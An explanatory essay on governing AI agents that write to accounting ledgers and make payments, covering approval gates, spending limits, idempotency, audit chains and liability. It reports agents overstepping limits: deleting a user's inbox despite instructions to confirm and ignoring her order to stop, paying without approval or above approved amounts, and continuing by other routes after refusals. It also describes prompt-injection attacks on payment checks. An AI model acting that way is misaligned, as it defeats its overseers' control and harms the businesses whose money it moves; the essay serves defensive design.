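Filters and labels limit what an agent can reveal, but an agent that posts accounting entries can do damage with data it is allowed to read, for example by paying a genuine invoice twice. Controlling these writes requires some different methods, because a ledger has its own rules for which changes are valid and how to correct wrong ones.

### Entries that balance and are still wrong

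Most companies use double-entry bookkeeping. Each transaction changes at least two accounts, and total debits (the left-hand column) must equal total credits (the right-hand column). When the online shop refunds $40, its accounting system debits the refunds account and credits the bank account. Software can easily reject an entry whose two sides differ, but this check catches few of the errors an agent is likely to make. For example, the entry still balances if the agent refunds the wrong customer or pays the same invoice twice.

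Accountants usually correct a wrong entry with a reversing entry, which repeats the original with the debits and credits exchanged. This works well if only the bookkeeping was wrong. If the agent posted the refund but the bank rejected the payment, a reversing entry restores the $40 that never left the account. If the $40 went to the wrong customer, though, the same reversing entry would make the books show money that the shop doesn't have. The shop has to record a debt instead:

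| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds the wrong customer | Refunds, $40 | Bank, $40 |
| Staff find the error | Owed by customer, $40 | Refunds, $40 |
| The customer pays it back | Bank, $40 | Owed by customer, $40 |

The second entry corrects the books, but the third may never happen, and then the shop writes off the debt as a loss. In *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that make payments, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain that research on language-model security often treats finance as just another application and ignores that transactions are irreversible.

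A payment and its ledger entry are separate changes, and one can succeed when the other fails. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) recommends analysing each change separately, because a workflow that fails may still have made some of its changes. For example, a refund call may return an error even though the money was sent.

### The Clark–Wilson model

Military work on computer security, such as Anderson's report, was mostly about keeping secrets. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error. They said businesses had long done this by letting clerks change the books only through set procedures that kept them consistent, such as double-entry bookkeeping, and by not letting any single clerk carry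 out every step of a transaction.

Their model applies the same ideas to software. It has four main terms, which the table applies to the shop.

| Term | Meaning | At the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data item | Data whose integrity the system must protect | The ledger |
| Unconstrained data item | Input that nobody has checked yet | A customer's message or an agent's proposal |
| Transformation procedure | A certified program that changes protected data | "Post refund" |
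| Integrity verification procedure | A test that protected data are in a valid state | A nightly check that the accounts balance and match the bank statement |

Only transformation procedures may change constrained data. Somebody must certify that each procedure leaves valid data valid, and the system then enforces a list of who may run which procedure on which data. A clerk on that list can run "post refund" on the refunds account but has no general right to edit it. Each procedure must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did. A procedure that accepts unchecked data must turn any input it receives into valid data or reject it.

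Certification takes human judgement, while a computer can do the enforcement. A system can therefore guarantee that every refund goes through "post refund" without guaranteeing that "post refund" is correct. Similarly, a governance gate can enforce a mistaken policy.

Clark and Wilson illustrate separation of duties with a purchase. One employee authorises the order, and others record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment. An employee who invents an invoice fails to get it paid, because no goods have arrived to match it. Employees who work together can still defeat this control, so Clark and Wilson suggest choosing the people for each transaction at random. They also bar anyone who certifies a procedure from running it.

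### An agent that proposes and a service that posts

Under this model, the shop's agent would run a procedure called "propose refund", which adds a line to a list of pending refunds, and would never write to the ledger itself. A separate posting service would check the proposal, instruct the payment system and write both sides of the ledger entry. Because the service fills in the accounts from a fixed template, the agent can't post an unbalanced entry or charge the refund to the wrong account.

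This arrangement suits refunds and supplier invoices, which follow a few patterns. It is less suitable for unusual year-end adjustments, where most of the work is choosing the accounts. An agent could still draft those, but an accountant would have to judge the draft.

The split achieves little if the posting service relies on the agent for its facts. Wu and colleagues at the security company Havenlon list four ways a second component can fail to add separation: the first component may change the second's rules, produce all the inputs it accepts, disable it or bypass it. If the proposal has a field called "duplicate payment confirmed" and the posting service pays whenever the agent has entered "yes", the agent still decides alone. To decide independently, the service would have to look up the two payments for order 118 itself.

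Maintenance routes need the same scrutiny. Wu and colleagues analysed a protocol from their own company in which an ordinary action required five independently controlled parts of the system to cooperate, but a route that involved replacing a certificate required only three. At the shop, an administrator who can both edit the posting service's rules and reset the agent's credentials may be able to make a payment alone, even if the workflow diagram shows otherwise.

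Having a second agent approve the first one's payments provides only weak separation of duties if both run on the same model, because a text that fools one has a good chance of fooling the other. Choosing the approver at random doesn't help if all the candidates run on the same model. A fixed check of the payment records avoids this problem. So does a human approver, though human approval has other difficulties.

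The posting service can also demand evidence from someone else's part of the process, such as the purchase order that the subscription renewal lacked.

### Authority–Inference Separation

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, August 2026) presents a detailed design for this division. The design starts from the principle that a model's judgment that a payment is right should never by itself make the payment possible.

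The agent produces a financial action intent, a proposal with fixed fields instead of free text. The fields include the agent's registered identity, the human responsible for it, the action, the amount, the recipient and the payment route. The model may attach its reasons, which can help people diagnose a mistake later but do not affect the decision.

A control component outside the model then applies fixed rules. It compares the intent with the agent's mandate, the current policy, any approvals and the state of the accounts. It returns either a denial or a signed token, with a code for the reason in both cases. The token goes to an adapter, the software that communicates with the bank, which performs its own check before it pays:

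Execute(I, t) = 1 ⇔ Verify(τ) = 1 ∧ Bind(τ, h(I)) = 1 ∧ t < t_exp ∧ Unused(n_τ) = 1

Here I is the intent, t is the time and τ (tau) is the token. The symbol ∧ means "and", so the adapter pays only if all four conditions hold:

- Verify(τ) = 1 means that the token is authentic.
- Bind(τ, h(I)) = 1 means that the token belongs to this exact intent. The hash h(I) is a short value computed from the intent, and any change to the intent produces a different hash.
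- t < t_exp means that the token hasn't expired.
- Unused(n_τ) = 1 means that nobody has used the token's one-time number before. The adapter marks the number as used in the same step in which it accepts the payment.

Suppose the control component approves a $40 refund to the card that paid for order 118. If a fault or an attacker changes the amount to $400 on the way to the bank, the request no longer matches the hash in the token, and the adapter refuses it. The token also records the policy version, so the adapter rejects the token if the shop has changed its refund policy since the approval. The token therefore permits much less than a reusable credential for refunds of up to $40 would.

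### What the 36 attacks show

Gong and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on 48 made-up cases, using the same twelve scenarios for treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. Eight cases were legitimate, 36 were attacks, and in the other four the company paid for a service that never arrived. They compared the full design with an agent that could reach the payment adapter directly, and with one whose orchestration layer (the code around the model) checked each payment beforehand. The table shows how many attacks took effect.

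| Attack | Attempts | Direct agent | Checks in orchestration layer | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount too high, wrong asset, expired mandate or missing approval | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated policy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Prompt injection that overrides the check | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Recipient or payment route changed after the check | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Second use of an authorisation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
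| Total | 36 | 36 | 20 | 0 |

The checks in the orchestration layer caught every payment that plainly broke the rules. They failed when something changed after the check, when the same authorisation was presented again, or when the check itself was out of date or overridden. A company that already validates payments in this layer could use the middle rows of the table as a list of what to add.

The zero is weak evidence that the design is secure. The test used no language model, and Gong and colleagues wrote the attacks, the two weaker set-ups and the full design themselves. They note that results of exactly zero or 100% are expected when a mechanism is either compulsory or absent. Like an ordinary software test, theirs shows that the prototype rejects nine kinds of attack it was built to reject, in four settings each. It doesn't measure how often a real attacker would succeed. The 20 out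 of 36 doesn't measure how often harness checks fail in practice either, since adding more over-limit payments to the test would have lowered that share. The test also didn't include stolen keys, a compromised control component or simultaneous requests.

All three set-ups accepted all eight legitimate payments, which is reassuring but a very small sample.

A more basic gap is that the design can't recognise when a permitted payment is wrong. If planted text leads the agent to propose a $40 refund the shop doesn't owe, and no rule compares refunds with the payment records, the control component will issue a valid token for the refund.

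Four transactions still needed follow-up because the payment was correct but the service had not been delivered. Both weaker set-ups marked these transactions as complete once the payment was made. The full design kept each one open as a mismatch and recorded its age, when to escalate it and who could write it off.

### Checking a write against records already read

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the gap by comparing each proposed change with what the agent has looked up. Its "ledger" is a log of observations, not a set of accounts. When a read tool returns a record, fixed code stores it in the log under a label such as "orders.1234". The agent receives the whole log before each turn, so the model doesn't have to search a long conversation for an order's status.

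A gate uses the same log to check every call that would change something. In the retail test, the gate had 12 rules. For example, an order must belong to the customer who signed in, a return must be for a delivered order, and a refund must go to a payment method in the records. The gate can allow the call, block it, or send it back with the rule it broke.

When the shop's agent handled the complaint about order 118, nothing forced it to look up the payments before it issued the refund. With a rule of this kind, the gate could refuse any refund that didn't name a payment in the log, so the agent would have to call "find payments" first. The rule has to require that evidence explicitly, because the gate in LedgerAgent otherwise doesn't treat a missing record as a violation.

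Uddin and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer-service tasks and ran each task four times. The table shows the share of tasks completed in a single run and the share completed in all four runs, without and with LedgerAgent.

| Model | Retail, single run | Retail, all four | Telecom, single run | Telecom, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.5% → 70.6% | 24.6% → 41.2% | 90.8% → 76.5% | 71.9% → 64.0% |
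| GLM-5 | 61.0% → 67.1% | 26.3% → 35.1% | 80.3% → 75.9% | 50.9% → 62.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33.6% → 58.1% | 7.0% → 21.1% | 81.8% → 74.8% | 53.5% → 58.8% |

The retail results are good, especially for consistency, which matters a lot in accounting. But single-run success in telecom fell for all three models, possibly because the telecom customers could change the system themselves, which could put the agent's log out of date. Overly strict rules could also have caused the drop.

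These figures measure completed tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about wrong writes. A test in a fourth field, telehealth, also suggests that part of the improvement comes from presenting the records clearly rather than from the gate. The system had no gate rules in that field, and single-run success still rose for all three models, though the test had only 20 tasks.

Relying on an old observation is especially risky for payments. For example, a customer might dispute a charge with their bank in the minutes between the agent's lookup and its refund. *Provable Compliance* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from ChainIT, proposes setting a maximum age for each kind of evidence and requiring a new lookup once the evidence is older than that. The posting service should probably check a payment's status again immediately before refunding it.

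### Seven payments of $3,800

All of these checks judge one payment at a time, so a company also needs a limit on the total. In an example from Blackburn and colleagues, a procurement agent may pay for approved cloud services up to $5,000 a payment and $25,000 a month. It makes a single payment of $3,800, which is within both limits. Suppose it goes on to make more payments of the same size that month:

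6 × $3,800 = $22,800, which is within $25,000

7 × $3,800 = $26,600, which is not

The seventh payment must fail even though it is well below $5,000, so the gate has to keep a running total.

A gate that adds up past payments can still let an agent exceed its monthly limit if two requests arrive together. Suppose the agent has made five payments totaling $19,000 this month and submits two more, of $3,800 each, at the same moment. Two copies of the gate each read the total as $19,000, add $3,800 and get $22,800. Both approve, and the month's total rises to $26,600.

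The remedy is to reserve the amount against the limit before paying it. The system checks the limit and makes the reservation in one atomic step, so no other request can come between them.

| Event | Paid | Reserved | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five payments complete | $19,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Sixth request reserves $3,800 | $19,000 | $3,800 | $2,200 |
| Seventh request asks for $3,800 and fails | $19,000 | $3,800 | $2,200 |
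| Sixth payment completes | $22,800 | $0 | $2,200 |

In ChainIT's design, the system issues a one-time credential only after reserving capacity, and ties the credential to that reservation and that exact payment. The white paper reports no test results, and several of the components it describes were still in development or only proposed. But the reservation step is well understood, and shops do much the same when they hold the last item in stock for a customer who is checking out.

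A company also has to define its monthly limit carefully. If the count restarts on the first of each month, the agent can pay $22,800 on the last day of January and another $22,800 the next morning. A limit over any 30 consecutive days prevents this. If ten agents each have a limit of $25,000, together they can pay out $250,000. An agent may also get around the $5,000 limit on single payments by splitting a $9,000 invoice into two payments of $4,500, which fit within the monthly limit. To catch this, the company needs a rule about the total paid on each invoice.

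If a supplier sends $3,800 back, the company could let the agent spend that amount again that month, since the money is safe, or leave the month's total unchanged, since a series of returned payments may mean that the agent is malfunctioning. The second option seems safer for an agent that works unsupervised. The company can do either if the ledger records the payment and the return as separate, linked events, as ChainIT's design does.

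### When the bank doesn't answer

Suppose the posting service sends the sixth payment to the bank and receives no reply. The bank may have refused the payment, or it may have paid but its confirmation never arrived. Sending the request again could pay the supplier twice, while giving up could leave the supplier unpaid.

The usual way to prevent duplicate payments is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a payment request and reuses when it repeats the request. The payment system stores the key with the outcome. If a second request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored outcome instead of processing the payment again.

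An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only if the retry carries the same key as the original request. After a timeout, a model may produce a new tool call, and if the harness gives every call a fresh key, the payment system will treat the two as unrelated. The posting service should therefore derive the key from the debt, for example the supplier and invoice number. The key then stays the same if the agent tries again a week later or a different agent takes over the work. Payment systems may delete old keys, so the company also needs its own lasting record of which invoices it has paid.

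Choosing what identifies a debt is difficult. Amount and recipient aren't enough, because a supplier may properly send two invoices for $3,800 in a month. An invoice number can also fail if the supplier sends a reminder and the agent, reading from a scan, gets a slightly different number the second time. For refunds, the order number is too broad, since a customer may return two items from the same order on different days. The shop could use the identifier of the original payment plus a number for each approved return, and separately refuse any refund that would take the total refunded above what the customer paid.

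The single-use token in Authority–Inference Separation only prevents the same token from being used twice. In all four replay tests, the adapter accepted a token once and refused it the second time. But an agent that asks again can receive a new token for the same invoice, unless the control component also checks that the invoice is unpaid. The token can also be used up before anyone knows whether the payment worked. A blockchain can settle the payment and mark the token as used in a single step, but with an ordinary bank these are separate events.

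The reservation should stay in place until the payment's outcome is known. If the system releases the $3,800 after the timeout, the agent appears to have $6,000 available and could make another payment of $3,800. If the unanswered payment did go through, the total is then $26,600, which exceeds the monthly limit even though each check gave a correct result. Instead of releasing the money, the posting service should ask the bank about the original key and pass the case to staff if that doesn't establish whether the payment went through.

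### A reconciliation agent that wouldn't stop

Companies find lost and duplicated payments by reconciliation, which means comparing two sets of records and explaining every difference. They have started giving this work to agents, and in one case the agent's own activity was the expensive part.

The case, which involved no attacker, comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report from Google's security business, and became more widely known through Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. According to Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, an unnamed global financial-services firm had an agent that reconciled anomalies in its accounting ledger, with direct read and write access to internal billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a field that should have held data but didn't,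 and called a formatting tool to deal with the record. When the tool failed, the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

These figures work out to more than four calls a second at roughly $3.30 each. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy for financial agents, and at the second-highest, people review an agent's transactions only periodically. Such reviews could hardly have caught this in time, since a daily review would have found the damage many hours later.

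A monthly limit on payments wouldn't have helped either, because the money went to cloud services. Even if the agent had been trying to pay someone, each failed attempt would have released the money reserved for it, so the total would never have reached the limit. The firm needed a separate limit on attempts, including failed ones. Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, recommends a budget and a cap on the rate of calls, with a check before each call that costs money. A billing alert would have come too late. If a cap had stopped the agent after 200 calls, the bill would have been about $670.

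The cap must allow for busy periods such as month-end, which may require far more calls than an ordinary day. If a normal run took up to 300 calls, a cap of 1,000 would rarely interrupt legitimate work and would still have limited the loss to about $3,300. The harness could also stop much earlier when the same call fails several times on the same record, and add that record to a list for staff. LedgerAgent's gate has rules against loops for a similar purpose.

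Giving the agent a few corrupted records before it went live might well have exposed the loop. Developers have long tested accounting software this way, with missing and malformed values. Churchill argues that adversarial testing couldn't have found the problem because there was no adversary, but that is true only of tests that do nothing more than simulate attacks.

The agent disrupted transactions because it had direct access to the databases. Under the Clark–Wilson rules, it could have changed billing data only through a certified procedure, which would have rejected any correction it couldn't turn into a valid entry. This would have protected the transactions but not prevented the cloud bill, because the agent might still have submitted thousands of useless proposals and paid for every call.

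## Human approval and the record of who decided

Some calls need a judgement that nobody can write down as a rule beforehand. For example, whether the invoice agent should renew the document-signing subscription depends on if the company still wants it, which somebody in the finance department probably knows. A gate that can defer a call, as well as permit or deny it, lets the company ask that person first. An approval is a decision, made outside the agent, to let a deferred call run.

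An agent that only asks for permission in the chat doesn't meet this definition, because the harness would forward the call whatever the answer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

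### What the approver sees and what then runs

OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. If the request reads only "Allow the payment tool?", the finance manager learns almost nothing about the renewal. A useful request would show that the company is about to commit to another year of the subscription, which account the money comes from and which vendor receives it.

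An approver sometimes needs more than a full description of the call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. An approver could spot the problem only by knowing what the user originally asked for and how the agent made the file.

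The approval also has to cover the exact call that later runs. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, required agents to get approval for a particular action and amount through a review queue. Agents running on Gemini, Opus and Sol models broke this rule in 41 attempts. In 31 of them the agent acted without approval, in five it paid more than the approved amount, and in five it paid $20.47 too little. One agent read that its revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, when it had approval for only $43,650. The agents had access to the approval status, but the payment system did not refuse transfers that lacked a matching approval. The token in Authority–Inference Separation would block such transfers, because it stops working if anyone changes the payment.

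The agent must not be able to alter or forge the approval. It also shouldn't write the description that the approver reads, because a mistaken or manipulated agent may describe the tool call wrongly. Hossain and colleagues therefore take the tool, the file and the recipient from a separate recorder.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a framework in which an approval can satisfy a requirement for review but can't expand the agent's delegated authority. If the agent has no authority to sign contracts, a clerk who clicks "approve" on a contract renewal doesn't let the agent sign it. Separation of duties also prevents whoever started a transaction from approving it.

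### How carefully people review

The case for human approval is that a person can have information the gate lacks, and can refuse an action that breaks no written rule. The usual objection is approval fatigue, where people who get many requests stop paying close attention to them.

Most of the data comes from coding agents, because they have asked for permission the longest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the same agent presents for approval, so they seem able to object when a request requires thought.

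To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

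The drop from 17% to 5% fits the fatigue explanation, although testers who got through more prompts may have been less careful to begin with. The 17% is more worrying because it means even fresh reviewers approved five out of six dangerous commands, so a company can't fix the problem just by giving reviewers more breaks. The testers had nothing to lose in a test environment, which probably made them less careful than an accountant would be with the firm's money. Anthropic also had a product to promote as the alternative.

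*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that people may keep approving because they have a deadline, so vendors shouldn't treat repeated approval as a sign of growing trust.

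In one of two experiments that come closer to office work, Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, and people who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven. Eighteen requests are hardly enough to tire anyone, so many participants presumably thought the extra actions looked reasonable. Approving such actions may be harmless when people supervise their own errands, but in a company the person approving often has no right to extend the task.

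Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four displays and gave each person 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
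| Plus exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plus the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging it around the effect may have reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points (adjusted), but the 95% credible interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) suggests caution, because its new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

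Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than a real approver would see. Suppose the shop's staff receive 1,000 requests, ten of them unsafe. At the rates for the best display, they would approve two or three of the unsafe requests, refuse about 141 of the 990 legitimate ones, and spend more than nine hours on the review. In practice, they would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds because they would almost never see an unsafe one.

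### Asking less often

An obvious way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval only when the decision matters. If the shop's agent issues 200 refunds a day and each takes 33 seconds to review, staff spend nearly two hours a day on approvals. If the gate sends them only the five largest refunds, they could spend ten minutes on each and still finish in under an hour. Ten minutes is enough time to look up the payment instead of relying on the agent's request.

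Fewer requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In another part of Yan's experiment, participants first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced requests from 18 to an average of 10.9, but about 60% of the out-of-task actions went through, compared with 40% when people were asked about every action. Of the 148 out-of-task actions that ran, the rules allowed 15 and participants approved the other 133 when the agent asked. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed the decision.

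The two versions differed in several ways, so it isn't clear why people approved more. The owner of a company's payment policy can also write "never" for new contracts, an option that Yan's participants seldom used, and stop individual employees from overriding that rule.

The other option is to let software review the low-risk calls. In Anthropic's auto mode, a separate model reviews commands that could do real damage, but not actions such as reading a file. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, and text planted in a record can't reach the reviewer directly.

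In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It did worse in an earlier test on real incidents, missing 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic had collected in which an agent went beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls.

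In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automatic reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Such a reviewer could well make a similar mistake with the subscription renewal, by accepting "process the invoices" as permission to renew. Automatic review therefore seems weakest at judging whether a task authorises an action, which is also where a company most needs a person.

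Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI says advisory checks, such as a model's review, should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Under this advice, the shop would leave ordinary replies to automatic review, enforce refund limits with fixed rules, and keep human approval for new contracts and unusually large payments.

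A refusal also has to cover other ways of doing the same thing. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Anthropic's harness stops the agent or hands over to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A gate could go further and apply the finance manager's refusal to any payment that would renew the subscription, whichever tool the agent uses.

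### What the audit record has to join

An approval is of little use in a dispute if nobody can show who gave it and for what. The audit record is the stored evidence of a call, the decision on it, the authority behind it and its effect. These facts usually start out in different systems, so the record has to join them. The table shows a record of the renewal, assuming that the gate deferred it and a manager refused it.

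| Item | In the record |
|---|---|
| Initiating person | The accounts clerk who assigned the work |
| Agent | The invoice agent, with its software version |
| Task | Process this month's approved invoices |
| Proposed call | Pay the document-signing vendor for another year |
| Policy version | The payment policy in force at that moment |
| Decision | Deferred by the gate, then refused by the finance manager |
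| Effect | None |

The last row matters even when it is empty, because OpenAI wants investigators to be able to tell attempts the company blocked from actions that took effect. The policy version matters because the rules may have changed by the time someone reviews the decision. Kaul and colleagues propose a signed "governance receipt" that identifies the exact delegation and policies behind each decision, so that an outside auditor can re-evaluate the call and check that the result matches. The service creates the receipt when it finishes evaluating the policy, so the company still needs the bank's records to show whether any money moved.

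These records also show which employee approved what, when, and after how many seconds. A company could use them to notice that a reviewer is approving requests without reading them, but a manager could also use them to rank employees, who may not know that the records exist. OpenAI warns that stored prompts and context can create privacy obligations, and recommends keeping references and details of the decision while minimising the content. For a complaint about order 118, the record could hold the complaint's identifier and leave the customer's words in the CRM system. The company should also decide who may read the approval times, and for what purpose, before it starts collecting them.

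### A gate that writes before it answers

Companies often use hash chains to make audit records hard to alter. Each record includes a hash computed from its own contents and the hash of the record before it. If somebody changes or removes an earlier record, the later hashes no longer match.

A hash chain doesn't reveal that its newest records are missing, because the remaining records form a shorter chain with every link intact. Suppose the gate permits a $450 refund, the agent issues it, and the database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. The chain still passes its check, even though the money has gone and there is no record of why.

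In *No Decision Without a Record*, a November study, Shaw (2026) tested the Oathpost gate, which stores the record of each decision before sending the decision. If Oathpost can't store the record, it returns no decision, and a fail-closed caller refuses the call.

Shaw sent the gate a steady stream of requests and caused 13 kinds of fault, including a database crash, a cut network connection and a full disk. Each request had its own identifier, and the program that sent it kept a separate list of the answers it received, which Shaw then compared with the chain. Over 70 runs, including five without a fault, the gate received 155,946 requests and returned 125,112 decisions, each of which had exactly one record in the chain.

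To test whether the comparison could detect a loss, Shaw also ran the gate with a database setting that confirms a record before it is written to disk. Five crashes under this setting lost seven decisions, with at least one lost in each crash, and every chain still passed its own check.

Shaw acknowledges that the finding of zero losses should be interpreted cautiously. Each kind of fault occurred in only five runs, and no losses in five database crashes would be statistically compatible with a loss in up to 45% of such crashes. The design is a better reason for confidence, because it rules out this kind of loss as long as the database keeps what it has confirmed. Shaw didn't test power failures, which can make a database lose confirmed records, or a dishonest administrator. Up to several hundred of the newest records at a time had no signed checkpoint yet, so an administrator could have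 deleted them without leaving a trace. Regularly sending the latest hash to somebody outside the company would make such deletions easier to detect.

Because of the faults, the gate also recorded 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of those returned, arrived after the two-second deadline that Oathpost's own client software uses. A fail-closed agent would have given up by then, so the chain would list a permitted refund that never took place. An auditor who added up the permitted refunds would overstate the total and would have to compare them with the payment system's records.

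At low load, storing the record first took 12.9 of the 28.6 milliseconds that the server spent on a decision, or about 45%. Records in one chain have to be written one at a time, which limits how fast one customer's agents can get decisions. In five repetitions on one laptop, they could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second (range 19.4 to 63.9) with 99% of the answers arriving within half a second. Each customer has a separate chain, and four customers together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

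Most of the waiting came from communicating with the database and preparing the record. Only about a fifth came from writing to disk, so the distance to the database matters more than the speed of the disk. Shaw estimates that adding three milliseconds to each exchange with the database would roughly halve the limit.

A shop that issues 200 refunds a day would not notice any of these delays. The more noticeable problem would be that its agent stops whenever the record store fails.

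### Who answers for an agent's action

OpenAI holds that the person or organisation that deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. This position benefits a company that sells models, but businesses treat most of their other software the same way, and an agent can't pay compensation or appear in court.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, made a similar argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that Ferguson objected to talking about agents as if they were people, because this could shield companies from liability for results they caused. He argued that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*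 (Brinsa, 2026), the remark concerned cases in which AI companies had claimed that a system slipped out of control, but the records later showed it doing what it had been told.

Brinsa points out that PocketOS doesn't quite fit that description, because the agent broke its written rules. But people had created the token the agent used and left it where the agent could find it. Several companies can share responsibility for a failure like this. In Brinsa's example, an agent answering a complaint discloses private information. The user only wanted a draft, but the company that deployed the agent had connected it to customer records and email, and the application's developer had set it to send without confirmation.

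Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised each task, and with what permissions and limits, to withstand an FTC investigation. That goes further than any reported remark by Ferguson, the FTC chairman. Ferguson's remarks show how he may want to enforce existing law, but Brinsa notes that no statute, rule or court decision yet supports them. Ferguson has also opposed holding a supplier liable merely because somebody could use its product to deceive, so the FTC under him might treat a model's developer more leniently than the company that gave the agent its access.

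Other American law may reach agents less easily. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws fit agents poorly, partly because the main federal statute requires a person to have acted intentionally. This matters most when an agent breaks into someone else's system without being told to. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules while Congress was drafting bills.

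OpenAI's guide cites NIST's published analysis of the responses to its request for information on agent security. The analysis summarizes outside comments and doesn't create legal duties. Banks and brokers also answer to financial supervisors, and a firm remains responsible for any payment it delegates to an agent.

As Shaw explains, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and both the providers and the companies that deploy them must keep those logs for at least six months. These rules don't apply yet, and a 2026 amendment moved their starting dates to December 2027 and August 2028. An agent that only refunds duplicate payments probably won't count as high-risk, so the shop would have to decide for itself how long to keep its records.
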